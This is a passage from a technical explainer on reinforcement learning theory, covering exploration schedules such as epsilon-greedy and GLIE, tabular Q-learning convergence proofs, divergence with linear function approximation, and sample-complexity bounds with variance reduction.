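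The proposed remedy is to add random noise to each action's estimate, divided by the square root of the number of times that action has been tried, and to take the action with the highest result. This reduces regret to order √(AT) log A. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) finds that plain softmax can still do nearly as well as greedy choice when a bandit has many near-optimal actions, since the agent then has little need to find the best one. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* kept τ fixed in its experiments because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in lowering it.

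### Greedy in the limit, with infinite exploration

With many states, the agent may know one state well and another hardly at all, so a single ε for the whole problem is a crude tool. Singh and colleagues set out two conditions on the behaviour policy, which they call GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration":

1. The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
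2. In the limit, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1.

Infinite exploration lets the table converge to Q*, and greediness in the limit makes the agent's behaviour optimal as well.

Singh and colleagues prove that epsilon-greedy meets both conditions with

ε = c/n(s), where 0 < c < 1

and n(s) counts the visits to state s. They assume that every state can be reached from every other. On the i-th visit to a state, each action has a probability of at least c/(iA). The sum of these probabilities over all visits is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that the agent takes each action infinitely often. The ordinary lemma would require independent choices, but here each choice changes the table and so affects later ones, which is why the proof needs an extended version.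 Meanwhile ε itself goes to zero.

An ε that falls as 1/n(s)² shrinks too fast, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.64. With two actions, an action that never looks best gets an average of 0.82 random tries over an infinite run, and the agent has a 36% chance of never trying it. If ε stays constant, every action gets infinitely many tries, but the second condition fails.

Basing ε on the number of visits to a state, rather than on the time step t, helps the agent keep exploring states it rarely reaches. If ε were 1/t and the agent visited a state only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its exploration probabilities at that state would add up to about 0.11, so it would probably never explore there.

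However, GLIE only describes behavior in the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. With two actions and c = 0.9, an action that doesn't look best gets about 6.5 random tries in a million visits, far too few to correct a bad early estimate if rewards are noisy. The schedule that Auer and colleagues used also falls as 1/t, but its numerator is 1,200 in the example above, compared with less than 1 here.

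Singh and colleagues also give a GLIE schedule for softmax, which keeps each action's probability at least of order 1/n(s). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the schedule's regret in a bandit grows more slowly than T, but that it is easy to construct cases where it grows as T raised to a power arbitrarily close to 1.

### When the world changes

All these schedules assume that the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapts more slowly as its exploration decays, while one that keeps exploring can always adapt but never behaves optimally.

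Suppose the first of two actions always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0 for 5,000 rounds and 1 after that. The agent can discover the improvement only by trying the second action at random. With ε fixed at 0.1, this takes 20 rounds on average. With ε = 1/t, the agent has a 71% chance of never trying the second action in rounds 5,001 to 10,000.

A constant ε may not be enough either. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) analyzes an epsilon-greedy agent that estimates each action's value by the plain average of all that action's past rewards. It proves that for every constant ε there is a bandit with a single change on which this agent has regret of at least T/8. By comparison, the lower bound that applies to every algorithm in a bandit that never changes is √(AT)/20.

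The proof uses one bandit for very small values of ε and another for the rest. In the first bandit, the rewards switch as soon as the agent has tried every action once, and the agent then takes A/ε rounds on average to randomly try the new best action. In the second, the best action changes halfway through, and the agent's average rewards adjust slowly. In one example, the first action gives a reward of 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 for the next 5,000, while the second action does the reverse. The first action's average falls from 1 to 1/2 only around round 10,000, when the second action's average also reaches 1/2. The agent therefore prefers the wrong action for practically the whole second half, whatever the value of ε.

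The theorem is stated for a constant ε, but the argument also holds if ε only decreases. The new best action then gets no more random tries after the change than before, so its average rises even more slowly.

A constant learning rate solves the problem of slow averages. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 1 falls below 0.1 after 22 tries with zero reward, and an agent with ε = 0.1 would switch within a few dozen rounds. But an agent can't update its estimate for an action it has stopped trying, whatever the learning rate, so in a changing world it needs both a constant α and an ε that stays above zero. Many practitioners lower ε only to a small positive minimum, as in the training of the deep Q-network.

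Mendelson and Tadmor show that the worst-case regret of epsilon-greedy remains linear even if the algorithm is restarted from scratch at regular intervals, and that 100 restarts multiply the lower bound on regret for an unchanging bandit by 10. They also prove linear regret for a standard method based on uncertainty, so random exploration is not the only cause.

In a problem with several states, an action's estimated value changes during learning even if the environment never does. Moving right from cell 1 of the corridor looks worthless until the entries for cell 2 have risen, so a schedule that cuts exploration before then can leave the agent with the wrong action. A suitable decay can still work in such problems. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves that regret grows more slowly than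 the number of steps under a slightly smoothed version of epsilon-greedy.

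## Why tabular Q-learning converges

Q-learning comes with a guarantee. An agent that never stops trying every action will, given unlimited time, learn the exact value of each one. Watkins outlined the proof in his thesis, and Watkins and Dayan completed it in 1992. Their theorem covers the tabular algorithm with γ below 1. The table converges to Q* with probability 1 if

1. there are finitely many states and actions,
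2. the rewards are bounded,
3. the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and
4. for every pair, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … of its successive updates lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Convergence "with probability 1" allows for exceptions, such as a run in which a slippery move fails every time, but all such runs together have probability zero. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that requiring the learning rates to sum to infinity already requires infinitely many updates, because finitely many numbers below 1 can't add up to infinity. The requirement of infinitely many visits is still worth stating separately, because visits depend on how the agent explores, while the designer can choose the learning rates directly.

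The usual choice is α = 1/n, where n is the number of updates to the state-action pair. More generally, α = 1/n^ω satisfies the step-size conditions for any ω with 1/2 < ω ≤ 1.

### What fails without each condition

If the learning rates shrink too fast, an entry's starting value permanently biases its estimate. With α = 1/(n+1)², the rates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Even after infinitely many updates, the starting value still has a weight of (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. Moving right from cell 3 of the corridor always gives a reward of 1, but an entry that starts at 0 would converge to 0.5.

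A constant learning rate has the opposite fault, because the entry never settles when outcomes are random, as on the slippery floor. If an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, an entry with α = 0.1 fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces this to about 0.035, but the initial value's influence then takes roughly ten times as many updates to fade. If nothing in the environment is random, a constant rate does not prevent convergence.

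When actions lead to further states, a constant learning rate α also biases the average of the table's entries. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves, under suitable assumptions, that this bias is roughly proportional to α. It arises because the maximum in the target isn't a linear function of the fluctuating entries. Averaging the table over time smooths the fluctuations but doesn't remove the bias. Running the algorithm at α and at 2α, then subtracting the second average from twice the first, removes most of it because the proportional errors cancel.

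A finite sum of squared learning rates is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Zhang (2025) notes in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that rates such as 1/n^0.4 violate this condition, and points to a newer proof method for them.

The condition on visits is needed because an agent that always leaves a two-exit corridor by the left exit never corrects its entries for moving right. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker condition when outcomes are random. An agent that tries a slippery move only ten times has about a one in ten million chance of failing every time. If that happens, it cannot learn from those tries that the move usually works.

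A finite table matters for the same reason. An agent that walks down an endless corridor without turning back updates each entry only once. The bound on rewards is stricter than necessary, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, replaced it with the requirement that each reward have a finite variance. Rewards still need some limit. A reward that follows the Cauchy distribution has no expected value for the table to converge to, and the average of a million draws is as widely spread as a single draw.

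Without discounting (γ = 1), Q* may be infinite, for instance if the agent can move back and forth between two states and collect a reward of 1 each time. Watkins and Dayan extended the theorem to this case for tasks in which every policy eventually ends the episode. Tsitsiklis extended it further to shortest-path problems in which a bad policy can keep the agent circling forever. His proof assumes that endless circling gives a total reward of minus infinity and that the values in the table stay bounded. He showed that they do stay bounded when rewards are never positive.

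The theorem counts updates separately for each pair, but many programs lower α according to the total number of steps t. Zhang remarks that practitioners rarely use separate counters and that these mostly make the proof easier. If the agent tries a pair on a steady 5% of steps, the learning rates at those steps still add up to infinity. The two methods can differ when exploration fades. In a problem with one state and two actions, let ε = 0.9/t and α = 1/t. An action that never looks best is then chosen at step t with probability 0.45/t, so its learning rates add up to only about 0.74 on average over an infinite run. The agent tries the action infinitely often but may never learn its value, a problem that separate counters avoid.

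### The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error

Write BQ for the table that one sweep of value iteration produces from a table Q:

(BQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

B is the *Bellman operator*, and the Bellman optimality equation is BQ* = Q*. The proof of convergence depends on the fact that if two tables Q and Q′ differ by at most D in every entry, then BQ and BQ′ differ by at most γD in every entry.

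To see why, first compare the two tables' maximums in some state s′. Let b be the action with the highest value in Q. Then

max Q(s′,·) = Q(s′,b) ≤ Q′(s′,b) + D ≤ max Q′(s′,·) + D

The same argument with the tables swapped gives max Q′(s′,·) ≤ max Q(s′,·) + D. The two maximums therefore differ by at most D, even if they come from different actions.

Now subtract (BQ′)(s,a) from (BQ)(s,a). The expected reward r(s,a) is the same in both and cancels. What remains is γ times an average, weighted by the transition probabilities, of differences between maximums. Each of these differences is at most D in size, so their average is too, and

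|(BQ)(s,a) − (BQ′)(s,a)| ≤ γD

This holds for every pair, which completes the proof. Mathematicians call such an operator a *contraction*. Taking Q′ = Q* shows that a sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. The Bellman equation also can't have two solutions, because B would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also gives a bound on how much value an agent loses because of errors in the table. If no entry is wrong by more than ξ, an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry loses at most 2ξ/(1−γ) in value compared with the optimal policy. As the table converges to Q*, the value of the agent's policy therefore converges to the optimal value.

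The contraction property depends on measuring error by the largest error in the table. Suppose there are three states with one action each, all leading to state 1, and the table is correct except for an error of 1 in the entry for state 1. With γ = 0.9, a sweep leaves an error of 0.9 in all three entries. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the square root of the sum of squared errors has risen from 1 to about 1.56.

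### How averaging removes the noise

An agent can't compute BQ, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Each target it sees is a noisy sample of one entry:

target = (BQ)(s,a) + w

As on the slippery floor, the noise w averages zero, whatever has happened before. Q-learning thus makes the update

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α(BQ)(s,a) + αw

*Stochastic approximation*, the theory of solving equations from noisy samples in this way, goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. Existing results didn't apply directly to Q-learning. Tsitsiklis explains that a standard proof method needs a smooth measure of error, such as the sum of squares, that falls on average with each update, but the Bellman operator is a contraction only for the largest error. Tsitsiklis extended the theory to cover Q-learning, and *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming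 Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) did so at about the same time.

Tsitsiklis's proof separates the noise from the rest of the update. Consider first what the noise would do on its own:

W ← (1 − α)W + αw

With α = 1/n, W is the average of all the noise so far, which goes to zero by the law of large numbers. For other learning rates, each update adds at most α² times the variance of w to the variance of W. The squares of the rates have a finite sum, so the total variance that later updates can add shrinks towards zero. Each update also multiplies the old W by 1 − α, and because the rates themselves have an infinite sum, repeated multiplication shrinks the contribution of any old noise towards zero.

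The rest of the proof proceeds in stages. The errors are bounded from the start. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and no starting entry exceeds R/(1−γ), then no target can exceed R + γR/(1−γ) = R/(1−γ).

So let D be a bound on every error from some time onwards, and take γ = 0.9. By the contraction property, (BQ)(s,a) is always within 0.9D of Q*(s,a). Without noise, each update would move the entry a fraction α of the way towards a value whose error is at most 0.9D. The error would therefore stay below a bound Y that starts at D and follows

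Y ← (1 − α)Y + α × 0.9D

Y approaches 0.9D, again because the learning rates add up to infinity. With noise, the error is at most Y plus the size of W. Once every pair has had enough updates, Y is below 0.92D and the size of W is below 0.03D, so all errors are below 0.95D and stay there.

The same argument then applies with 0.95D in place of D. After 90 stages the bound is less than a hundredth of D, and it keeps falling towards zero. The argument works for any other γ below 1, with a factor between γ and 1 in place of 0.95.

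Jaakkola and colleagues put the argument into a general theorem about processes of the form

Δ ← (1 − α)Δ + αF

where Δ is the error in an entry and F is the error in its target. Δ converges to zero if, besides the conditions on the learning rates, the expected F is never larger than γ times the largest current error, and the variance of F grows no faster than the square of that error. The second requirement allows for targets that become noisier as the table's entries grow. The theorem also covers TD(λ), a related method for predicting the value of a fixed policy.

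### The original proof, with a deck of cards

Watkins and Dayan had instead imagined a stack of cards, each recording the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of the agent's experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the most recent on top, and the bottom card holds the table's starting values.

Watkins and Dayan use the name *action-replay process* for a game played with this deck. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for the first card that matches s and a, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player receives the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value for s and a, and the game ends.

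After two of the earlier episodes in the corridor, the deck contains two cards for moving right from cell 3. Each gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With α = 0.5, a player who moves right from cell 3 has a 3/4 chance of getting heads on one of them, and otherwise receives the starting value of 0. The average value of the move is therefore 0.75, which equals the table's entry at that point.

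Adding a card to the deck shows why this agreement holds for every entry. The player uses the new card with probability α and gets r + γ max Q(s′,·), computed from the cards below it. Otherwise (with probability 1 − α), the player continues as if the card weren't there, which is worth the old Q(s,a). The probability-weighted average of these two values is the Q-learning update, so the table always contains the optimal action values of the game.

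The last step is to show that the game comes to resemble the real environment. As the deck grows, the conditions on the learning rates ensure that the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones. The match is poorer lower in the deck, but only a limited number of moves matter because of discounting. A player who starts high enough will almost never get far down in that many moves. The game's optimal values therefore approach Q*.

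Tsitsiklis calls the 1992 proof "very clever" but found a gap in it. The proof implicitly treats the sequence of updates as fixed in advance, which rules out an agent that chooses its actions based on what it has learned. Strictly read, it therefore doesn't apply to epsilon-greedy. The newer proofs do, because they only require the noise to average zero given the chosen action, however the agent chose it. Jaakkola and colleagues objected that the card game works only for Q-learning and hides Q-learning's connection to stochastic approximation.

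Regehr and Ayoub returned to the card game in 2021 because it requires little background, and their version lets the agent's choices depend on its experience. The Robbins–Monro theorem, as they quote it, is too broad. It requires only that each noisy sample have the right average. Using the result of one coin flip as every sample would meet that requirement, but the noise would never average out. The proof is easy to repair because in Q-learning each next state has the right distribution even given the full history.

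Slips like these are one reason Zhang had a computer check a convergence proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The proof is roughly 10,000 lines long. It covers an agent that follows one fixed policy, with learning rates of 1/(t+2)^ν for ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang thinks the framework would need major changes to cover a behaviour policy that changes with the table, such as epsilon-greedy.

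### When epsilon-greedy visits every pair often enough

With a fixed ε above zero, epsilon-greedy takes each of A actions with probability at least ε/A, whatever the table contains. This is enough to keep it trying every action in every state if some policy, even a bad one, can get from every state to every other. Nanda and Chen prove that if such a policy exists, every policy that gives all actions a positive probability can also get from every state to every other.

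The reasoning is short. If there are S states, a route from one to another needs at most S − 1 moves. Each move requires a particular action, which the agent takes with probability at least ε/A, and a particular outcome, which has some probability of at least p. From anywhere, the agent therefore reaches a given state within S − 1 steps with probability at least

(εp/A)^(S−1)

This number may be tiny, but it is the same for every attempt and doesn't depend on the table. The chance of failing on every one of infinitely many attempts is zero, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An ε that falls slowly enough, as in the GLIE schedules, also ensures this.

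In the corridor, the agent's return to cell 1 after each exit counts as a transition, so the agent can reach every cell from every other. An agent with ε = 0.1 therefore meets the theorem's conditions even if its table wrongly favours moving left everywhere and it reaches the exit only once in thousands of steps.

Nanda and Chen also show that Q-learning can fail to converge to Q* when no policy can reach every state from every other. In their counterexample, every state has a single action, every reward is 1, and γ is 0, so every entry of Q* is 1. The simplest case has two states. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. State 1 is *transient*, meaning that the agent eventually leaves it for good. If the agent starts there with an entry of 0 and α = 0.5, it updates the entry once, to 0.5, and never returns to correct it. If it starts in state 2, the entry for state 1 stays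 at 0. No choice of learning rates can prevent this failure for every starting table and starting state.

Nanda and Chen conclude that their reachability assumption is necessary, which is true only if a single uninterrupted run has to get the whole table right. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires only infinitely many updates, which an experimenter can supply by putting the agent back in state 1 from time to time. The wrong entry is also harmless in this example, because the agent makes no decision in state 1 and never returns to it on its own. The problem is more serious when a transient state involves a real choice. If an agent gets one chance to pick between two doors that lock behind it, it can't learn from a bad choice, with Q-learning or any other method.

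### No deadline and no promise about reward

The theorem gives no number of steps after which the table will be accurate. Each stage of the proof lasts until every pair has had enough updates and the noise has averaged out, and there is no limit on how long that takes. In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the learning rate of 1/n met the conditions, but the table was still far from correct after 100,000 trials. Tsitsiklis left the speed of convergence to further research, and later work has produced finite-time bounds.

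Convergence of the table also does not imply good behaviour during learning. An agent with ε = 1 chooses every action at random and satisfies all the conditions if each state can be reached from every other. Its table converges to Q*, which would let it act optimally if it stopped exploring, but its behaviour never improves while ε stays at 1.

### Divergence with function approximation

A table needs a separate entry for each pair, which is impossible when there are too many states to visit. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters. In the linear case, the designer describes each pair by a list of numbers φ(s,a), called features, and the estimate is their weighted sum:

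Q(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …

The agent learns the weights θ. After each step, it changes each weight by α times the temporal-difference error times the corresponding feature. Watkins showed in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

A classic counterexample has two states, one action and one weight, θ. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are 0. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimated values are θ and 2θ. Both true values are 0, so θ = 0 represents them exactly.

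Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent learn equally often from both states. An update in state 1 has a target of 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, which is larger than the estimate θ, so θ grows by 0.8αθ. An update in state 2 has the same target but an estimate of 2θ. The error is −0.2θ, and multiplying by the feature gives a change of −0.4αθ. On average, each update multiplies θ by

1 + 0.2α

Unless θ starts at exactly 0, it grows without limit, however small α is. With α = 0.1, a thousand average updates multiply it by about 400 million. There is only one action, so the maximum in the target doesn't cause this growth.

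The Bellman operator still shrinks the largest error here. With θ = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, and one sweep changes both to 1.8, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8. But no single θ can make both estimates 1.8. The least-squares fit is θ = 1.08, which gives estimates of 1.08 and 2.16 and raises the largest error to 2.16. A table doesn't need this fitting step, because each entry can take its new value directly.

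Whether θ diverges also depends on where the data come from. An agent that followed the transitions would spend almost all its time in state 2, where each update multiplies θ by 1 − 0.4α, so θ would converge to 0. With γ = 0.9, θ diverges only if more than a third of the updates come from state 1. Learning from another policy's data can therefore cause divergence here, although it is safe with a table.

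Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a condition under which linear Q-learning is stable. They assume that the data come from a fixed distribution that includes every pair. If the agent always valued the next state by the same policy π, an average update would multiply the error in the weights by a fixed matrix,

A_π = I − α E[φφᵀ] + αγ E[φφ′ᵀ]

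where φ is the column of features for the current pair, φ′ is the one for the next state and the action that π takes there, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-state example, this "matrix" is the single number 1 + 0.2α.

In Q-learning the highest-valued action can change as the weights change, and the matrix changes with it. Engineers call this a switching system, and *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) describes the greedy policy as the switching signal. Even if every matrix shrinks errors when used repeatedly, alternating between them can make errors grow. The *joint spectral radius* is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any ordering of the matrices can produce. Lee and Lim prove that if it is below 1, the average update converges exponentially fast to a single set of weights from any starting point. For updates that use random samples, they bound the remaining error.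 The limiting weights give a table that stays the same when one applies the Bellman operator and then fits the features to the result. This table is generally not Q*, which the features may be unable to represent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. One of Lee and Lim's examples has one state and two actions, whose features are 1 and −2. An average update multiplies the weight by 0.397 when it is positive and by −1.304 when it is negative. The joint spectral radius is 1.304, because the weight's magnitude would grow by that factor at each update if the second multiplier always applied. But the second multiplier makes a negative weight positive, after which only 0.397 applies, so the weight always converges to 0.

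A test may also fail just because α is too large. Another of their examples has one state, one action and a feature value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each average update multiplies the weight by −4, whereas with α = 0.01 the factor would be 0.9.

The condition has limited use as a practical check. Computing the matrices requires the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent doesn't have, and there is one matrix for every way of assigning an action to each state. Three states and two actions give 8 matrices, while 20 states and four actions give about a trillion.

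Other recent results cover data produced by the agent's own policy. Meyn, in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers linear Q-learning with a smoothed form of epsilon-greedy. If ε is small enough, then under mild conditions the weights stay bounded and the equation that defines their possible limit has a solution. In the tabular case, by contrast, convergence holds for any ε above zero. With features, a large ε makes the data less like what the greedy policy would produce, as in the two-state example.

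Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, combine softmax with a fixed share of random actions and show how fast the weights approach a bounded set. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the softmax temperature must rise in proportion to the weights once they are large, so that growing estimates don't keep making the agent greedier. The paper conjectures that other smoothed exploration rules with this scaling would also keep the weights bounded.

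Bounded weights may still fail to converge, or may converge to a poor solution, and Meyn lists convergence as an open problem. These results also depend on the estimates being linear in the weights, and a deep Q-network's estimates are nonlinear.

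## How fast Q-learning converges

The convergence theorem does not bound how long Q-learning takes, and some learning rates that satisfy its conditions are too slow to be useful in practice. In a problem with a long horizon, Q-learning with a poorly chosen α can take longer than the age of the universe to produce an accurate table, even if nothing in the problem is random.

### Why α = 1/t is too small

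Suppose a problem has one state and one action, which leads back to the same state and always gives a reward of 0. The true value is 0, and the entry starts at 1. The target is γQ, so each update gives

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αγQ = [1 − α(1−γ)]Q

With α = 1/t at the t-th update, the entry after T updates is the product of the factors 1 − (1−γ)/t. For small x, 1 − x is close to e^(−x), and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is close to log T plus a constant. The error therefore shrinks roughly as

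e^(−(1−γ) log T) = T^(−(1−γ))

At γ = 0.99, this is T^(−0.01). The error is still about 0.87 after a million updates, and reaching 0.5 takes about 2^100 (10^30) updates. Progress is this slow because the early, inaccurate targets weigh as much as the late ones, as they did in van Hasselt's roulette experiment. That experiment used γ = 0.95, at which more than half of an initial error remains after 100,000 updates with α = 1/n.

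Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that the exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) is inherent in this learning rate. They also proved that if α = 1/t^ω, with ω strictly between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially in 1/(1−γ). In the one-state problem, halving the error takes the following numbers of updates:

| Learning rate at update t | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
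|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 530 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1/t^0.8 | about 57 | about 700,000 |
| 0.1 at every update | 69 | 693 |
| 1/(1 + (1−γ)t) | 10 | 100 |

The last rate also falls in proportion to 1/t in the long run, so it meets the conditions of the convergence theorem. But it starts close to 1 and ends up 1/(1−γ) times as large as 1/t. With this rate, the error after T updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1−γ)T).

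When outcomes are noisy, a rate that falls slowly has a cost too, because it averages over fewer recent samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, list Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for α = 1/t^ω. Ignoring logarithms, the number of updates that each entry needs for an accuracy of ξ is at most of order

(1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω))

The first term comes from noise and the second from the starting Q-table. Raising ω towards 1 shrinks the first term but makes the second grow without bound. At ω = 0.8, both terms contain the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). This is the best compromise for long horizons, but the first term then scales with the accuracy ξ as 1/ξ^2.5.

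Another option is to lower α linearly so that it reaches zero at a final step chosen in advance. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* describes good empirical results with this schedule and aims to supply the missing theory.

### Sampling every pair from a simulator

Many papers assume a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, so that they can study the speed of learning separately from the difficulty of exploring. In each round, the program draws one next state for every pair and updates the whole table. With S states and A actions, a round uses SA samples.

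Li and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and an accuracy ξ of at most 1, Q-learning needs at most on the order of

SA/((1−γ)⁴ξ²)

samples, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bounds had a fifth power. The result holds for the rate in the last row of the table, with an adjustment for logarithms, and also for a constant rate of order (1−γ)³ξ².

Q-learning does need the fourth power in the worst case. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with four states and at most two actions per state in which Q-learning, starting from zeros, needs at least about 1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²) rounds with either type of schedule. Other methods need only the third power of 1/(1−γ), which is the best any method can do in the worst case. One such method estimates the transition probabilities from the samples and runs value iteration on the estimates. At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms,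 the fourth power gives 100 million samples per pair and the third power gives 1 million.

### How the maximum slows learning down

The most important of the four states has two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually keeps the agent there, but sometimes sends it to a state with no further reward. At γ = 0.99, the chance of leaving is about 1 in 297, and the important state is worth exactly 75.

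A rough calculation shows where the extra factor comes from. If the table is nearly right, the target for either action is about 75 when the agent stays and 1 when it leaves, so its standard deviation is about 4.3. With a small constant α, the two entries differ because they are updated from different samples, and their maximum exceeds their mean by about 1.7√α on average. Both entries then use this maximum in their next targets, and the feedback multiplies the excess by 75. With α = 0.0001, Q-learning overestimates the state's value by about 1.3.

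Keeping the overestimate below 1 requires an α of at most about 0.00006. But at that rate each round removes less than a millionth of the error in the starting table, so an initial error of 75 takes more than 5 million rounds to shrink to 1. A program that instead calculated the value from how often the agent left would have a typical error of 1 after about 104,000 tries.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. The gap between the entries is of order √(α/(1−γ)), and feedback multiplies it by about 1/(1−γ). Keeping the error to at most ξ therefore requires α to be of order (1−γ)³ξ², which is the constant learning rate in Li and colleagues' theorem. The influence of the starting table shrinks by a fraction of about α(1−γ) per round, so it becomes negligible after on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²) rounds.

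With only one action, no maximum pushes the entry upwards. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so α can be larger by a factor of about 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues proved that the number of samples plain Q-learning needs then grows only as the third power of 1/(1−γ), which is the best possible.

Double Q-learning targets exactly this overestimation, but Li and colleagues considered it unclear whether it provably needs fewer samples than the ordinary algorithm.

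### Variance reduction

If noise in the entries causes the overestimate, less noisy targets should reduce it. Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, does this with a technique from stochastic optimisation. The algorithm runs in stages, which Wainwright calls epochs. At the start of each, it freezes a copy of the table, Q̄, and draws N samples for every pair to estimate BQ̄, the result of one exact sweep of value iteration on the frozen copy. Call this estimate G. During the epoch, the target for a pair (s,a) with sampled next state s′ is

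[r + γ max Q(s′,·)] − [r + γ max Q̄(s′,·)] + G(s,a)

The two brackets use the same s′, so most of the sampling noise cancels. The second bracket equals (BQ̄)(s,a) on average, and G replaces that amount, so the target is still right on average.

In the state worth 75, suppose the frozen table has a value of 70 and the current table has 71. An ordinary target is about 71.3 if the agent stays and 1 if it leaves, a difference of about 70. In the new target, the difference between the brackets is 0.99 if the agent stays and 0 if it leaves. The entries therefore fluctuate far less, and noise inflates the maximum less. G also has an error, but it comes from an average of N samples, so a large enough N keeps it small.

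Wainwright proved that this algorithm needs only on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ξ²) samples, up to a logarithm, which closes the gap. Its learning rate at step k of an epoch is 1/(1 + (1−γ)k), and Wainwright warns that 1/k would be exponentially slow here too. The algorithm has to store a second table and the estimate G, and it needs extra samples at the start of each epoch. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) combines this technique with another way of reducing variance. The resulting algorithm is also optimal in the worst case. When there is only one action, it adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem and uses as few samples as is theoretically possible.

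### Learning from a single run

An agent without a simulator updates only the pair it has just visited, so two properties of its behaviour policy also affect the speed.

*Coverage*, written μ below, is the long-run share of steps that the behaviour policy spends on its least visited state-action pair. It can't exceed 1/(SA), because the shares of all the pairs add up to 1. An agent that chooses each action in the corridor by coin flip, and returns to cell 1 after every exit, spends half its time in cell 1, a third in cell 2 and a sixth in cell 3. It splits its time in cell 3 evenly between two actions, so its coverage is 1/12.

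The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the agent's position hardly depends on where it started. If it is long, successive samples come from the same part of the environment, so a short run can be misleading.

For a fixed behaviour policy, Li and colleagues proved a bound of order

1/(μ(1−γ)⁴ξ²) + (mixing time)/(μ(1−γ))

steps, again ignoring logarithms. The first term is the simulator bound with 1/μ in place of SA, because every entry has to wait for its updates and the least visited one waits longest. The second is a start-up cost that barely depends on the accuracy. It exceeds the first only if the mixing time is longer than 1/((1−γ)³ξ²), which is a million steps at γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1. An earlier bound by Qu and Wierman was much worse, since it multiplied the mixing time by 1/μ² and by the fifth power of 1/(1−γ).

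The constant learning rate in this theorem depends on μ, which the agent doesn't know in advance. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* analyses what happens at any constant α between 0 and 1, assuming that the pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The error from the starting table shrinks at least about as fast as repeated multiplication by

1 − αμ(1−γ)

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and the least-visited state-action pair visited on a fraction μ = 0.01 of steps, halving the error from the initial Q-values can take up to about 69,000 steps. Even after that error has faded, noise leaves an error of at most order √α.

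### When the table chooses the actions

Both results assume a fixed behaviour policy, but an epsilon-greedy policy changes whenever the ranking of the actions changes. In the corridor with ε = 0.1, an agent whose table favours moving right everywhere has a coverage of about 1/62, and its rarest action is moving left from cell 3. With the same ε, coverage is only 1/8,040 if the table wrongly favours moving left everywhere. There is no way to know beforehand which kind of table the agent will have as it learns.

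Nanda and Chen proved a bound that allows the agent's policy to change during learning. Their agent acts uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise draws an action by softmax with temperature τ. They assume that some policy can reach every state from every other, but nothing more about how well the agent's own policies explore. With constant α, ε and τ, the influence of the starting table shrinks geometrically, and the remaining expected squared error is of order α, ignoring smaller terms.

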